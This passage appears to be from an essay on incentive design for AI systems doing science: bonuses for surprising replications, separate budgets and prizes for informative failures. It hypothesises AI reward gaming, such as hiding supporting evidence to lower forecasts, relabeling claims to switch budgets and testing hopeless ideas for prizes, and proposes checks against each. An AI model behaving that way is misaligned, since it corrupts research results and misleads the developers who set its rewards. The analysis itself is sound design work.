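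A developer could instead give a larger reward when a claim replicates despite a low forecast. The system would then get little reward for confirming what everyone already believes. But it could lower the forecast by leaving out supporting evidence or describing the claim badly, or it could look for surprising facts that are of no use to anyone. Smaldino and McElreath warn that highly surprising results are more likely to be false, so this remedy also needs strict checks.

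Separate budgets would protect work that replicators can't easily check. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker with strong incentives and the other tasks to another worker with weaker ones. A developer could train one AI system on replication results and have people evaluate the work of another that specializes in conceptual questions. The two systems would need separate weights, because otherwise training on replication results could change how the system handles conceptual questions. Researchers might also relabel a claim that would fail replication as conceptual to qualify for the other budget. To prevent this, the developer could let a replicator decide whether a claim is testable.

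Prizes for informative failures would reduce what researchers lose when an ambitious project fails. But like paying replicators only for failures, they can encourage studies too small to find anything. In the model by Tiokhin and colleagues, large rewards for negative results led to smaller samples. *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, an account of that work, explains that the rewards didn't depend on a study's statistical power. A developer should therefore pay for a failure only if the experiment was large enough to detect a worthwhile effect.

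The failed idea should also be one that informed people expected to work. Otherwise, a system could collect prizes by testing hopeless ideas. Gross and Bergstrom point out that when a journal accepts a study before the results are in, it protects the researchers from an unlucky result but may put unconventional ideas at a disadvantage, because reviewers have to approve the plan first.
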